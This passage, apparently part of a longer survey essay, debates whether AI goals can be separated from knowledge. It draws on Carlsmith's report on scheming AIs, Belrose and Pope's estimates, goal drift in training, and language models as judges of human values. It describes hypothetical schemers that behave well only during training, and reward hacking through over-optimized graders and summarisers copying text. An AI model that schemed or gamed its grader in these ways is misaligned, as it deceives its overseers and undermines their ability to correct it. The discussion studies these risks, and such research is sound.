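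Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate $N$ plans, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large $N$, they expect it to tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, which is the kind of over-optimization Gao and colleagues measured. They don't expect plans to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the classifier that estimates the risk learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. But this planner only scores the wording of a plan. A planner more like MuZero, which predicts the consequences of its actions, could find unusual ways to avoid lawsuits if its predictions were accurate enough.

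Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1% or less. Discussing their essay later, Steven Byrnes objected that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions, since many settings of a network's parameters produce the same simple function. Such a count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't rule out scheming, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its final goal was. Byrnes was less sure that this is a good way to think about the language models of the time.

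The agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin illustrates the disagreement. Zack Davis pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that training tends to find sensible generalisations. But the fix worked because the agent lost reward when it ran right and the coin was elsewhere, and a schemer that recognised every training episode would never lose reward in this way.

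Goal reductionism, if correct, would not refute the orthogonality thesis, because two systems could have the same knowledge and still behave in ways that we would summarise as opposite goals. The policy with the reversed reward showed such opposite behaviour without any identifiable component that stored a goal.

### How much the risk arguments need a goal slot

Belrose and Pope were answering *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that considers AIs both with and without a separate goal slot. Carlsmith calls an AI's goal-directedness "clean" if its cognition divides into a goal slot and an engine that would pursue whatever goal the slot held. He calls it "messy" if the AI's apparent goals come from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that are hard to separate from its abilities. He places people between the two. A person can plan an unfamiliar task, but may also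 take a biscuit when passing the jar without having decided to.

Most of Carlsmith's arguments assume an AI that pursues its goals competently in new situations and can reason about how to achieve them, but they don't require a clean division between its goals and its knowledge. People are messy in this way and some of them still seek power, so he thinks a messy AI might too.

Some arguments about scheming get weaker. If a model's goal sat in a separate slot, a small adjustment could turn a well-behaved model into an equally capable schemer. In a messy system, the change might have to reach many of the model's habits. A schemer might also do its work less well. Carlsmith imagines two equally strong and intelligent people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Bob will probably do the job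 worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals.

Messiness also affects whether a schemer could protect its goal. According to what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, once an AI is trying to get as much reward as possible, training creates no pressure to change its final goal and will only improve its abilities. He tests this idea by imagining an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. All the while, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith doubts that this would only make the altruist better at stacking. The person might well come to love neat stacks and be revolted by crooked ones.

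This is mildly reassuring if an AI has a harmful goal, since ordinary training might wear the goal away. But training would be just as likely to wear away a good goal. If developers gave a messy system the values they wanted and then trained it for years to write better code, they couldn't assume the values would survive.

Carlsmith also reports an objection from Katja Grace that applies even to a system that stores its goal separately from its knowledge. Suppose a schemer wants to make paperclips and behaves well in training only so that it can make them later. A schemer that wanted to make staples would behave the same way, so the reward doesn't favour either goal. The goal could drift while the system's knowledge and behaviour in training stayed the same.

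### Goals that determine how an agent describes the world

The worry so far has been that knowledge determines goals, but research on animals and people suggests that goals influence knowledge. Amir and colleagues trace reinforcement learning's separation of goals from knowledge partly to Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. They take their alternative from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under one concept because the things serve the same purpose. Different objects count as cups to a thirsty person because each can help quench thirst.

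Their theory replaces ordinary states with telic states, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, give the formal definition. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all finite experiences, each a sequence of observations and actions, and let $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ be the set of all probability distributions over them. A goal $g$ is a ranking of these distributions, and $A \sim_g B$ means that it ranks $A$ and $B$ equally. The telic states are the groups that result from putting equally ranked distributions together:

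$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café belong to one telic state and the rest belong to another. The definition uses distributions because the outcome may be uncertain. If you care only about how often you get coffee, two habits of choosing a route belong to the same telic state if each takes you past the café 40% of the time.

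To apply the idea, Amir and colleagues analysed records of rats that chose between two wells after smelling an odour. They modelled each rat's goal as a set of weights on larger drinks, shorter waits and the right-hand well, and looked for the weights that best fitted its behaviour. The real rats had larger weights on big drinks and short waits than simulated rats that chose at random, but not on the right-hand well.

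In this theory, a new goal brings a new set of states, so an agent's description of its situation depends on its goal. But the goal itself remains a free parameter. Any ranking $g$ produces its own telic states, and the definition favours no ranking over another. In the analysis of the rats, the lists of possible observations and actions also stayed fixed while the researchers varied the weights. If the theory is right, an AI with unusual goals might divide up the world in unusual ways, which would make it harder to understand but not less likely to exist.

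### Language models as judges of what people value

Knowledge might also make it easier to give an AI a good goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long emphasised how hard human values are to specify. In an example by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, but doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4 could already judge most such cases about as well as an ordinary person. He argues that people will soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

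Barnett argues that a judge people can consult is more useful than knowledge hidden inside a system that might lie or refuse to answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced AI not to understand them. If another system were trained to pursue the judge's verdicts, the goal would again be stored separately, because the judge would be a separate network.

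Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what it prefers. The complexity of human values matters because it increases how much information has to get into the system's preferences, and there is no reliable way to put it there. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that good language abilities would justify much more optimism only if someone had a way to use them to solve part of this problem.

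One comment compares Barnett's idea to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which a few lines of code could do without making a powerful AI safe. Others replied that a language model is a much better adviser than a stranger, because it can receive the full context, answer quickly and perhaps share the agent's own model of the world.

Some participants questioned whether predicting and preferring are different. Turner asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Stephen McAleese saw no clear distinction, and noted that a reward model starts from a language model and so should contain all of the language model's knowledge. But the same knowledge can serve opposite preferences, as it did before and after Puri and Prakash reversed their reward models. So showing that a network contains knowledge of human values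 doesn't show that it will act on them. Turner's question is still a good one, because a claim that a model lacks a preference also needs evidence, for instance from experiments like those on o3 that separate what users want from what the grader rewards.

As a compromise, Vojta Kovarik wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem is to make powerful systems care robustly. Those systems would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, generalise correctly to new situations and hold up under much stronger optimization. The last condition is a problem for Barnett's proposal because a learned judge is vulnerable to over-optimization.

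### Whether a goal that depends on knowledge is safer

A goal that draws on knowledge of people avoids some crude failures. Barnett recalls a talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI compared a misaligned AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. A language model asked to judge the broom's work would recognise the flood as a bad result, even if nobody had told it to consider flooding.

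Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested in reply to Barnett that what matters is how complex a goal is for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. As an invented example, suppose that describing what users want takes a million bits from scratch, but only 20 bits for a system that can already model people and just has to pick out the right concept. If training favours short descriptions as strongly as AIXI does, this makes the goal vastly easier to reach. But a system with a detailed model of people may also have one of its grader. If "whatever the grader rewards" takes 18 bits, it has four times the weight of the intended goal. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths in a real network, so the intended goal could instead have the shorter description.

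Knowledge of what people approve of can also include their shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels to train policies to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and the policies learned to copy whole sentences. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. OpenAI, however, judged that the human summaries captured the overall message better. Its researchers suspected that labellers were saving time by looking for copied text, an easy way to check accuracy. A reward model that predicted the labellers perfectly would have learned this habit too.

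A goal that depends on knowledge may also change when the network's representations do, as in Puri and Prakash's experiment. A learned goal may have other parts that no one chose, such as the greater weight that Llama-based reward models give to freedom.

Detailed knowledge of what people value also makes it easier to act against those values. The reversed policy could produce what the labellers most disliked only because its reward model had learned what they disliked. If the reward model had learned less about people's preferences, the same bug would probably have produced text that was just gloomy or dull.
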